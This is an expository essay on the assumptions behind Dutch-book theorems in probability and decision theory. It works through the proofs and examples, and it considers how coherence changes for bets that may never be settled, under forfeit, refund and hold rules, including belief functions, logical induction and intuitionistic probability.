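# What Dutch-Book Theorems Assume: Observable Outcomes, Available Bets and Agents Without Internal State

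## What does the Dutch-book theorem say, and what does its proof take for granted?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. According to the Dutch-book theorem, an agent whose betting prices break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, and by the converse theorem an agent whose prices obey them is not. Frank Ramsey mentioned the connection in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem in 1931. The name came later, and Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, finds it in print by 1955. He considers one common explanation, that seventeenth-century Dutch merchants were known for canny dealing, rather speculative.

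Philosophers care about the theorem because they use it to argue that rational degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, since anyone whose degrees of belief break those rules is exposed to a sure loss. Few people dispute the mathematics; the debate is over its assumptions about the bets, the world that settles them and the agent who accepts them.

A state is one complete way for things to turn out, in as much detail as the bets need. An event corresponds to the set of states in which it happens. A bet on an event pays its stake if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent's price for an event is the amount at which the agent will buy or sell a bet on it with a stake of 1. For a stake of 10, the agent pays or collects ten times as much. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the standard set-up the agent's price for an event equals its credence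 in that event.

The simplest Dutch book needs two bets. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes a man called Alan who has a credence of 0.60 that all whales are mammals and 0.50 that not all whales are. A bookmaker sells him a bet on each claim, with a stake of £1.

| Alan's net result | All whales are mammals | Not all whales are mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim, bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
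| Bet on its negation, bought at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both bets together | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Alan pays £1.10 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay £1. If his prices had been £0.40 and £0.50, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from him for £0.90 and collected £1. Alan avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to £1.

Similar recipes exist for every law of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* goes through them one by one. An agent with a negative price for an event will pay someone to take a bet that can never cost that person anything. An agent whose price for a certainty is 0.90 will sell for 0.90 a bet on which it must pay out 1. Skyrms's *Coherence* uses an imaginary bookie at a horse race to illustrate the law that the probabilities of incompatible events add. One contract pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, a second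 pays a pound if Molly wins, and a third pays a pound if either wins. The bookie values the first two at one ounce each and the third at four ounces. A customer buys the first two for two ounces in total and sells the bookie the third for four. Whichever horse wins the race, any pound the customer owes on the third contract is covered by a pound from one of the first two, so the customer keeps two ounces.

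### The theorem and its proof

One geometrical argument covers all of these cases. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the agent has prices for m events. Each state then corresponds to a list w of m zeros and ones, with a 1 in the place of every event that happens in it. Write q for the list of prices and s for a list of stakes, positive where the agent buys the bet and negative where it sells. The agent's net gain in the state w is

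s · (w − q) = s₁(w₁ − q₁) + … + sₘ(wₘ − qₘ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes s that makes this sum negative in every state. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives de Finetti's definition in essentially this form. Stakes may be positive or negative, so the opponent decides who buys and who sells.

A probability distribution gives each state a weight of zero or more, with weights that add up to 1. It reproduces the agent's prices if the price of each event equals the total weight of the states in which the event happens. The theorem is that if no distribution reproduces the prices, there is a Dutch book. The converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that if some distribution does reproduce them, there is no Dutch book. Hájek rightly insists on the converse, because without it everyone might be open to sure losses, including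 agents whose prices obey the laws of probability.

The converse is easier to prove. If some distribution over the states reproduces q, then no choice of stakes makes the agent lose in every state. The average of the lists w, weighted by that distribution, is q, so the agent's average net gain is s · (q − q) = 0 for any stakes s. If the agent lost in every state, that average would be negative.

For the theorem itself, let C be the set of all weighted averages of the lists w, which mathematicians call their convex hull. A distribution reproduces q exactly when q lies in C. Suppose that it lies outside. C is closed, so it contains a point c nearest to q, and the bookmaker can choose the stakes s = q − c. Now take any state w. The straight line from c to w lies wholly in C. If it set off from c at an acute angle to the direction of q, a short step along it would lead to a point of C nearer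 to q than c is, and there is no such point. In symbols, (q − c) · (w − c) ≤ 0. Subtracting the squared distance between q and c from both sides gives

s · (w − q) ≤ −|q − c|².

The agent loses at least that squared distance in every state. This is a proof by a separating hyperplane, because the flat surface through c at right angles to s has q on one side and every state either on the other side or on the surface itself.

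In Alan's case the two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), C is the line segment between them, and q is (0.60, 0.50). The point on the segment nearest to q is (0.55, 0.45), so the stake in the proof is 0.05 on each claim and the loss is 0.005. Multiplying those stakes by twenty gives the bets in the table.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) follows the same route, with the difference between q and c as the book, but states the converse too strongly. It claims that an agent with probabilistic prices can never face a book that loses in some state and gains in none, but the converse rules out only books that lose in every state. The stronger claim fails when a state has weight zero. For example, an agent who is certain of an event will pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and so breaks even if it happens and loses 1 if it does not.

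The geometrical form also rules out some prices that the separate axioms allow when applied only to events that have prices. Suppose an agent has a price of 0.60 for P and 0.50 for "P or Q", and no other prices. No two of its priced events are incompatible, so the addition law does not apply. But a bookmaker who sells the agent the bet on P and buys the bet on "P or Q" from it gains 0.10 immediately. Later payoffs can only add to this gain, because "P or Q" pays whenever P does.

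Everything so far depends on a list of possible states, which someone has to choose. Someone who has heard of Fermat's Last Theorem but not of its proof might reasonably have a price of 0.50 for a bet on it. That price is coherent, meaning not open to a Dutch book, if the list includes a state in which the theorem is false. But if the list includes only what is mathematically possible, a single bet at that price can guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about truths such as "nothing is both red and green all over", which no rule of logic guarantees.

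### Where the proof uses each premise

Five premises connect this piece of geometry to an agent who bets.

Premise (a) is that the state alone settles every bet. The proof relies on it from the start, where every entry of w is a 0 or a 1. Both parties must learn which it is, and the loser must pay. Alan's loss is exactly £0.10 because one of his two bets is sure to pay, and it pays only if someone finds out about whales. De Finetti made this kind of verifiability part of what he meant by an event. Hájek lists cases in which a credence and a price may differ, starting with claims that nobody can verify or falsify. He also reports a more radical proposal by Brian Weatherson that, since a bet pays only on a verified outcome, the logic behind the theorem should be intuitionistic, which means "A or not A" is no longer automatically true.

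Premise (b) is that every event in question has a price at which the agent will take either side of a bet for any small stake. The proof relies on this at the step s = q − c. Nobody can tell in advance which entries of s will be positive, or their relative sizes, so the agent has to be ready to buy or sell each bet in whatever proportions are needed. Small stakes are enough because only the proportions matter. If Alan has no price for the negation, his 0.60 can't be used to guarantee him a loss. Coherent prices for some events still confine the probability of any further event to a closed interval, a result that de Finetti called the fundamental theorem of probability and that Mundici also proves. For example, prices of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B allow any probability from 0.30 to 0.60 for "A and B".

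Real traders seldom satisfy (b) exactly. Ramsey noticed that people are reluctant to bother with trifles, and large stakes frighten them. Bets also usually pay out some time after the trade, and the seller has the use of the buyer's money until then, so a single price for both sides is an idealisation.

Premise (c) is that a unit of money is worth the same to the agent in every state, and worth the same on top of winnings as on top of losses. The proof needs this for two reasons. First, it combines bets that the agent finds acceptable singly, and needs the agent to accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might take either of two wagers that cost two dollars each and sensibly refuse to take both. Second, the geometric argument produces weights that reproduce the agent's prices, but these weights are the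 agent's credences only if money is worth the same in every state. Someone who would need money more in a flood will pay more for a bet on a flood than their credence in a flood alone would justify.

Skyrms answers the first difficulty by setting the payoffs of bets in utility, units of value to the agent that add up by definition. He compares the difficulty to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which makes less than two quarts of liquid but doesn't show that arithmetic is wrong. His answer works, but the usual way to define utility relies on a theorem that derives both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences. Hájek observes that once this theorem is in hand, the Dutch book may be unnecessary. Skyrms would probably not mind, since he thinks that serious critics of the Dutch book have to challenge utility theory as well.

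Premise (d) is that neither the price nor the bet affects which state comes about. In the proof, the lists w stay fixed while the bookmaker tries different stakes. Hájek gives an example in which this premise fails. He may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates it when he bets on politics, so betting on Labour makes it less likely that she is in a good mood.

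Bets about the agent's own mind cause a subtler failure. Mahtani describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, and who has a credence of 0.80 that this is her credence. She will sell for 0.80 a bet that pays 1 if her credence about London is 0.75. Because it is, she loses 0.20, and a bookmaker who knew only her credences could have foreseen the loss. Yet it seems harsh to call her incoherent for being unsure of her exact credence. Her credences both set the price of the bet and determine its outcome, so once they are given, only one outcome is possible. Mahtani proposes calling an agent incoherent only if she would accept bets that together lose under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the claims. Alan still counts as incoherent because he loses whatever "whale" means, but Charlotte does not, because she would win under some interpretations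 of "credence".

Premise (e) is that a single agent holds all the bets and that its prices describe it fully. The same list q appears in every term of the sum, and the sum is that agent's net payoff. Suppose a husband's price for some claim is 0.60 and his wife's price for its negation is 0.50. A bookmaker who sells one bet to each is certain to gain 0.10 from the couple, although each of them may be coherent. David Christensen used this example to argue that one person's evaluations at different times may conflict just as innocently. Mahtani has a similar case with a single person, whose credence that a cricket match will be cancelled is ½ in the morning and ¾ by lunchtime. A bookmaker who knew of the change in advance could buy the bet from this person at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.75, for a certain gain of 0.25. How credences ought to change over time is a separate question, with its own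 Dutch-book arguments. In the basic theorem, the agent doesn't change between the first bet and the last, and nothing about it except q affects which bets it accepts.

### From the theorem to an argument about rational belief

The Dutch-book theorem is about betting prices, so the Dutch-book argument needs further claims to reach a conclusion about beliefs. Hájek's first reconstruction adds three, all of which critics have attacked: your credences match your betting prices; if a Dutch book exists at your prices, you are open to a sure loss to a bookmaker; and if you are open to such a loss, you are irrational.

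Brian Hedden objects that the first takes for granted part of what the argument is meant to prove, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If an agent has a credence of 0.60 in a claim, £0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true, provided that his credence in the negation is 0.40. Alan's is 0.50. If he weighs the possible gain of £0.40 by 0.60 and the possible loss of £0.60 by 0.50, the bet is worth £0.24 minus £0.30, a loss of £0.06, and he should turn it down. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if Alan sets each price from one credence and ignores the other.

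One objection to the other two claims is that there may be no clever bookmaker around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the bare possibility of a sure loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You can avoid that death by never going to Venice, but its possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. He has also pointed out that prices which allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. If Alan sells his two bets instead of buying them, he collects £1.10 and pays out £1. The same reasoning therefore gives a "Czech book" argument that one ought to violate the laws of probability.

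Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept bets that look favourable as well as bets that look exactly fair. For example, an agent with coherent prices of 0.60 and 0.40 will then buy the same two bets at 0.50 and 0.40, for a certain gain of 0.10. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, which removes the symmetry between gains and losses. The repair does not solve the problem of the missing bookmaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the argument in this literal form to be far from cogent.

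Waidacher's *Hidden Assumptions in the Dutch Book Argument* (1997) makes the broader objection that the argument applies only to situations with "a specific formal structure". Waidacher considers and rejects several attempts to extend it to more general situations, and concludes that the only remaining remedy is a far-reaching and highly implausible empirical hypothesis. Premises (a) to (e) are one way to state such a structure. Waidacher's general objection does not settle whether the argument can survive the failure of a premise, because that depends on which premise fails and what, if anything, can replace it.

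Ramsey avoided this problem by denying that the money matters. If someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, he wrote, that person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". He introduced the cunning bettor afterwards, as an illustration. Skyrms develops this reading by treating a betting arrangement as a function from states to payoffs. The contract on "Stewball or Molly" and the two separate contracts held together pay the same in every state, so they are one arrangement under two descriptions. The bookie values it at four ounces under one description and two under the other. This inconsistency is a fault even if nobody ever trades with the bookie. Similarly, Alan's two bets together amount to a promise of £1, for which he will pay £1.10.

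I find this version the most persuasive reply to the worry about absent bookmakers, but it depends on the premises as much as the literal version does. Two packages are "the same thing" only if the state determines what each of them pays, and their values add only if premise (c) holds or the payoffs are in utility. This version also fits some violations better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem need not have valued anything twice, since they have a single credence in the theorem, which is too low.

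In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen objects that Ramsey and Skyrms wrongly locate the fault in the agent's preferences. He imagines beings who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, and conflicting preferences could not explain it. Christensen proposes a looser link between credences and bets, in which a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the agent wants to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a credence sanctions a bet only when combined with some view of what the payoffs are worth. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, answers with a thought experiment. For any incoherent agent, there could be another with the same credences who cares only about the money in the present transaction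 and is offered the bets that make up a Dutch book. The second agent suffers an avoidable loss even though its desires and decision-making are in order, so the fault must lie in the credences the two agents share. This thought experiment secures premise (c) by stipulation, but it still requires bets that exist and that somebody can settle.

### Money pumps and other coherence theorems

A money pump is the counterpart of a Dutch book for preferences. Suppose an agent has A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a cent to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It then has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers use such trades to argue that rational preferences are not cyclic. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) groups the Dutch-book and money-pump arguments together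 because both infer a defect in a state of mind from the choices it leads to. The two arguments also make similar assumptions. The money pump requires that someone offers each trade, and that the agent has the same preferences at the third trade as at the first, whatever it has held in between.

Writers often group the Dutch-book theorem with several other results under the name of coherence theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the chances of the outcomes as given and assumed that an agent's preferences between gambles are complete (for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent), transitive, continuous and unaffected by components that two gambles share. They proved that such an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage did not take chances as given, but derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences between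 acts, which he treated as functions from states to outcomes. He too assumed completeness, and also that the value of an outcome does not vary with the state. The complete class theorems of statistics, which go back to Abraham Wald, start from a numerical loss for every decision in every state instead of axioms about preference. They consider the decision rules for which no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. With finitely many states and randomised rules available, every such rule minimises expected loss under some probability distribution over the states. A proof that an agent must have probabilities may therefore assume complete preferences, numerical losses or a willingness to bet on everything, and an agent that lacks one of these may still satisfy the conditions of another theorem.

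## What does coherence require when a bet may never be settled?

Flaminio, Godo and Hosni write in *Zero-probability and coherent betting* that de Finetti required that the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event "have been fixed in advance", so that the parties have nothing to dispute when the bet is due to be paid. "It will rain tomorrow" meets this requirement if both parties agree on a weather station. A claim about rain on some spot ten thousand years ago, or about the exact value of a statistical parameter, may not meet it, although most people would say that the claim is either true or false. People can still have credences in such claims and write bets on them, but the value of those bets depends on their terms for the case where the claim is never settled.

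### Facts, events and inaccessible sentences

Flaminio and his co-authors describe an agent's information as a set of sentences the agent knows to be true. The agent can move from its present set to certain larger ones, and it never forgets anything. A sentence is a fact if the present set already decides it. It is an event if the present set leaves it open but, whichever way things actually stand, the agent can reach a set that decides it correctly. It is inaccessible if it is also open but no set the agent can reach decides it. The same sentence may therefore be a fact for one person and inaccessible to another.

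Their theorem considers an agent that has coherent prices for some events and then prices one more sentence. If the new sentence is a fact, its only coherent price is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If it is inaccessible, its only coherent price is 0. Suppose the agent priced an inaccessible sentence at 0.20. An opponent, who may choose either side, would sell the agent the bet for 0.20. The agent could never learn anything that would oblige the opponent to pay, so it would be certain to lose 0.20. The negation of an inaccessible sentence is also inaccessible, so its price must be 0 too.

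This proof relies on a rule that a bet nobody can decide pays nothing and the seller keeps the price. The rule is missing from the paper's formal definition of a Dutch book, which requires a loss under every reachable body of information that decides all the sentences in the book. If one of the sentences is inaccessible, there is no such body of information, so the requirement holds trivially at any prices. Read literally, the definition makes even a price of 0 incoherent. The theorem is correct if the rule is added, but the rule is a contract term, and the parties could agree on a different one.

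Let p be the sentence that an electron has a certain position and q the sentence that it has a certain energy, where the agent can learn whether p is true or whether q is true, but not both. Then p and q are each events. The agent can refute "p and q" by finding that p is false, but can never verify it. Someone who buys a bet on "p and q" therefore either loses or waits forever for it to be settled, so in this framework the only coherent price is 0. The same is true of the other three combinations of p, q and their negations. Someone who found it natural to price all four at 0.25 would pay 1 for the whole set and never collect anything.

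Strictly speaking, "p and q" is not inaccessible, because the agent may refute it. It belongs to a fourth group of sentences, which are neither facts nor events nor inaccessible. The paper reports an unsuccessful search for natural conditions under which this group is empty.

In *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) conclude that some probabilities do not represent uncertainty that matters for decisions. This is reasonable as a claim about bets, but a price of 0 does not imply disbelief. Suppose that a fair coin falls off a ship and nobody will ever see how it landed. If buyers forfeit the price of undecided bets, a bet on either heads or tails is worth nothing. An agent can know this and still have a credence of 0.50 in heads.

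### Forfeit: the seller keeps the price

Jean-Yves Jaffray showed in 1989 what coherence requires when undecided bets pay nothing, a situation he called "partially resolving uncertainty". *How to assess coherent beliefs* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) extends his result to any collection of events. When payment is due, the parties learn only that the true state lies in a set B, called the verdict, which may contain one state or many. A bet on an event E pays 1 if every state in B belongs to E, and nothing otherwise.

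Let u(B, E) be 1 if B guarantees E in this way and 0 if it does not. An agent with prices q₁, …, qₘ and stakes s₁, …, sₘ then gains

s₁(u(B, E₁) − q₁) + … + sₘ(u(B, Eₘ) − qₘ).

A Dutch book is now a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative for every possible verdict. The formula is the same as in the classical proof, with verdicts in place of states, and the geometric argument still works. Each verdict corresponds to a list of zeros and ones, and prices are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. The price of an event is then the total weight of the verdicts that guarantee it.

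Prices of this form make up a belief function, a notion that Glenn Shafer introduced in the 1970s. To define one, give every non-empty set of states B a weight m(B) of zero or more, with weights that add up to 1. The belief function is

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B contained in A.

If the belief function Bel puts all its weight on single states, it is an ordinary probability distribution. Otherwise, Bel(A or B) is at least Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B), whereas for a probability distribution the two are always equal. Similar inequalities hold for three or more events.

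Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.3 to verified rain, 0.5 to verified dry weather and 0.2 to no verdict. It prices a bet on rain at 0.3 and a bet on dry weather at 0.5. These prices add up to only 0.8, so a bookmaker who had learned the classical theorem would buy both bets from the agent for 0.8 and expect to collect 1.

| Agent's net result | Rain verified | Dry verified | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
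| Bet on rain, sold at 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Bet on dry, sold at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both bets together | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 |

The agent loses 0.20 if there is a verdict and gains 0.80 if there is none. These results average to zero under the agent's own weights, since 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.2 × 0.80.

The agent's price for "rain or dry" is still 1, because every verdict guarantees it, even one that leaves the weather open. This undermines the idea that a bet on a disjunction is equivalent to separate bets on its parts. Skyrms's bookie valued the contract on "Stewball or Molly" at more than the two separate contracts together. Suppose the judges might be able to tell that one of these horses won but not which. Then the combined contract can pay when neither separate contract does, and the bookie's prices may be perfectly coherent. In that case, a customer who sold the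 combined contract and bought the separate ones, thinking the two ounces of gold were a safe profit, would owe a pound and have nothing to cover it.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) derive belief functions without a forfeit clause in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*. They drop the assumption that an agent buys and sells a bet at the same price, and measure belief in A by the highest price at which the agent will buy a bet on A. The lowest price at which the agent will sell that bet is 1 minus its highest buying price for a bet on "not A". With the weights from the weather example, an agent would buy a bet on rain at 0.3 or less and sell one at 0.5 or more.

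In their setting, an agent can avoid sure loss even if its prices don't form a belief function. They give an example with four states, in which an agent values each bet at the lower of two averages: its average payoff over states 1 and 2, and its average payoff over all four. This agent can never be sure to lose. It will pay 0.50 each for bets on {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and 0.25 for a bet on {2}. In a belief function, the prices for {2, 3, 4} and {2} would have to add up to at least as much as the prices for {2, 3} and {2, 4}, but here they add up to 0.75 and the other two add up to 1.00.

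Kerkvliet and Meester therefore add a condition they call B-consistency. For someone who knows only that the truth lies in some set of states, each bet guarantees its lowest payoff within that set. If the guarantees of one collection of bets never total more than those of another, whatever the set, the agent must not pay more in total for the first collection than for the second. They concede that any requirement beyond avoiding guaranteed losses is debatable. Under Jaffray's rule no such requirement is necessary, because each bet actually pays only what the verdict guarantees.

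Kerkvliet and Meester want belief functions mainly because an agent may have no evidence either way. Suppose a man claims to be a child's father, and nobody has tested his DNA. They think a starting probability of 0.50 misrepresents what is known, and would rather assign 0 to both fatherhood and its negation. A bettor subject to forfeiture might quote the same two zeros because nobody will ever carry out a test, so you can't tell from the prices alone which reason applies.

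Forfeiture also favours claims people can verify over claims they can only refute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, contrast "Bob will die" with "Bob is immortal". A bet on the second claim would be worthless under the forfeit rule, because Bob's survival so far never proves it. They suggest a contract that pays the holder 1 immediately and obliges the holder to return it if Bob dies. Ignoring the value of having the money in the meantime, the contract's price is the probability that Bob never dies. In the weather example, such a contract on rain would be worth 0.5, the combined weight of verified rain and no verdict. Writers on belief functions call this number the plausibility of rain.

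### Refund: the seller returns the price

If the seller must instead return the price when there is no verdict by an agreed date, the wager is a called-off bet. The seller of such a bet refunds the price if a stated condition fails, and here the condition is that somebody settles the question by that date. De Finetti used called-off bets to define conditional probability.

An agent has a credence of 0.5 that a rare bird still lives in a certain forest. If the bird is there, an expedition has a 0.9 chance of proving it. If the bird is not there, the expedition has only a 0.3 chance of ruling it out, because absence is harder to establish. The agent therefore gives a probability of 0.45 to a verdict that the bird survives, 0.15 to a verdict that it does not, and 0.40 to no verdict. Someone who pays x for a bet that the bird survives gains 1 − x in the first case, loses x in the second and breaks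 even in the third. The bet is fair if 0.45(1 − x) = 0.15x, which gives x = 0.75.

This price is well above the agent's credence of 0.5, but a refund price of 0.5 would be incoherent. Suppose the agent had that refund price and also traded bets on "there will be a verdict" at 0.60 and on "there will be a verdict that the bird survives" at 0.45. Everyone will know by the agreed date whether these two bets have won. A bookmaker buys the refundable bet from the agent for 0.50, sells the agent the bet on a verdict of survival for 0.45, and buys half a unit of the bet on a verdict for 0.30.

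| Bookmaker's net result | Verdict: survives | Verdict: extinct there | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable bet, bought at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Bet on a verdict of survival, sold at 0.45 | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Half a bet on a verdict, bought for 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| All three together | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

This profit disappears at a refund price of 0.75. In general, the refund price multiplied by the price of "there will be a verdict" must equal the price of "there will be a verdict in favour of the claim".

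The seller of a bet on an inaccessible sentence always refunds the buyer, so the agent can quote any price from 0 to 1 without risking a loss, and the theorem of Flaminio and his co-authors no longer holds. The price in their electron example is still 0, as long as the agent gives positive probability to a measurement that refutes "p and q", because the buyer of that bet sometimes loses and never wins.

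Under the refund rule, the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1, because the same verdicts settle both. Prices may not add up for other combinations of claims. Suppose Stewball and Molly each have a 0.4 chance of winning a race and a third horse has a 0.2 chance. The judges always recognise the third horse, but if one of the other two wins, they can tell which only half the time. A bet on Stewball reaches a verdict with probability 0.6 and wins with probability 0.2, so its refund price is one third, and the same is true for Molly. The judges can always settle a bet on "Stewball or Molly", so its price is 0.8, more than the two separate prices together. A single probability distribution produces all these prices, but each price is conditional on its bet being settled, and the combined bet is settled in more cases than the separate ones.

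### Hold: the bet stays open

Under a third rule, the owner keeps an undecided bet, and neither side forfeits or refunds anything. In each outcome that is still possible, the bet is worth what it would pay in that outcome. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this rule to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, some of which nobody will ever prove or refute.

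Garrabrant and his co-authors describe a market in sentences, with new prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow mechanical process keeps producing theorems. For instance, by day n it might have listed everything that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. The worlds that remain possible on day n are those that treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly and make all the theorems so far true. These worlds are the states, so the list of states shrinks as proofs arrive. A price of 0.50 for a difficult theorem becomes a mistake only once the process has ruled out the worlds in which the theorem is false.

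A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its open shares, calculated separately for each world still possible that day. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Garrabrant and his co-authors call a market a logical inductor if no trader that computes its trades in polynomial time can exploit it, and they give an algorithm that produces one. This requirement is weaker than coherence because prices on a particular day may allow a sure profit, as long as no such trader can exploit the market.

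Two kinds of trade constrain the price of a sentence that nobody will ever decide. The first is buying and reselling shares of a single sentence. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making an unlimited profit whether or not the sentence was true. The prices of a logical inductor therefore converge. The second is trading several related sentences together. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has listed "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every world consistent with its list, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market.

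From arguments like these, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices are probabilities over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms, and that a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that a market that paid out on proof would measure only whether a sentence is provable. Under the forfeit rule, every undecidable sentence would be worth 0.

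The trader in the example has paid $5 and will never receive anything, because neither A nor B will ever have a proof. The supposed victim is therefore $5 ahead in cash, just as the agent in the weather example was 0.80 ahead when no verdict came. The victim loses cash only if the contract lets a holder redeem a package of bets for a fixed amount as soon as the package is worth at least that much in every remaining world. With such a clause, anyone holding one bet on rain and one on dry weather could exchange the pair for 1 without waiting for a verdict, and prices of 0.3 and 0.5 would be open to an ordinary Dutch book. Without it, the argument depends on the view that two shares are worth at least 1 if one of them must be true, whether or not anybody ever pays.

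For the bird in the forest, the three rules give different prices even when the agent's beliefs stay the same. The last row of the table applies to an agent who values an open bet at 1 wherever the claim is true.

| Rule if there is no verdict | Bet that the bird survives | Bet that it does not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Refund | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

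The hold rule also requires a decision about which outcomes are still possible. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction does not connect the price of "some number has property F" with the prices of "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on, as probability theory would. This is partly unfair, since with the usual logical axioms the price of the general claim never ends up below the price of any instance. But it can end up above the prices of all the instances combined. For example, suppose F is the property of encoding a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, a finite check shows that any given number lacks F, so the price of each instance falls to 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot refute the claim that some number has F, so its price stays positive forever. The bet keeps its value because it would pay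 out in worlds that differ from the actual one but that no proof will ever rule out.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prefer to redesign the bet so that somebody can always settle it. Checking a general claim over larger and larger ranges of numbers can give the wrong answer. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it holds within every range from 0 to t because t is the largest number in that range. They also prove that no computable method of this general type can converge to the truth for all sentences with four or more alternating layers of "some" and "every".

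The paper's alternative is a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. To defend "some number is at least as large as every number", one player names a finite set of candidates. The opponent replies with a finite set of challenges, and a calculation decides who wins the dollar. The opponent can win this example by naming a number larger than all the candidates. The paper shows that, in its idealised market, the price of playing the game for a sentence tends to 1 if some computable strategy wins against every computable opponent. The bet is then on whether a player can compute winning moves, and a sentence may be true even if no such strategy exists. If neither side has a computable winning strategy, the price still converges, but the paper leaves open what the limit means.

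### Does betting on verification call for a different logic?

Constructive logicians identify the truth of a claim with the possibility of establishing it. In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2003) argues that anyone who measures belief by betting should consider doing the same. In his account, a bet on A wins when it becomes known that A. Suppose someone is pricing two bets, one that O. J. Simpson murdered his wife and one that he did not. The winner receives a dollar with interest from the date of the bet, so delay does not reduce the value of the payout. Weatherson thinks the person could still sensibly quote less than 50 cents for each bet, because the truth may never come out. Calling these prices incoherent would assume that one of the two bets must win, which is the point in dispute.

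Weatherson changes only the logic, from classical to intuitionistic. He keeps the rules that logical truths have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, a claim is never more probable than its logical consequences, and Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B). The prices of A and "not A" can then add up to less than 1, because "A or not A" is no longer a logical truth and can have a price below 1. He also proves a Dutch-book theorem and its converse for bets of this kind, which together show that an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its prices are intuitionistic probabilities.

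The weather example shows how this differs from a belief function. Inquiry starts at a point where nobody knows the weather, and it can branch to known rain or known dry weather. The chances that it ends at these three points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Weatherson's price for "rain or dry" is 0.8, because a bet on a disjunction wins only when one of its parts is known. The belief function gives 1, because the bet wins as soon as people know that one part or the other holds. These different terms for disjunctions lead Weatherson's theory to give up the law of excluded middle, while the belief function gives up additivity.

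Weatherson aims his case mainly at critics of probability theory who already tie truth or belief closely to evidence, and he grants that other readers may see this tie as a drawback. Gilbert Harman, whose observation about bets Weatherson takes up, drew the opposite conclusion, that if a betting account of logic leads to intuitionism, this counts against the account.

The most direct objection is that a claim may be true even if nobody ever verifies it. Simpson either killed his wife or did not, and a bet that pays only on discovery is a bet that people will come to know he did, which is a different claim. The difference is clearest with intuitionistic negation. In the tree picture, "not A" holds at any point from which inquiry can no longer reach A. Once it became certain that nobody would ever find out how the coin in the sea had landed, bets on "not heads" and "not tails" would both win.

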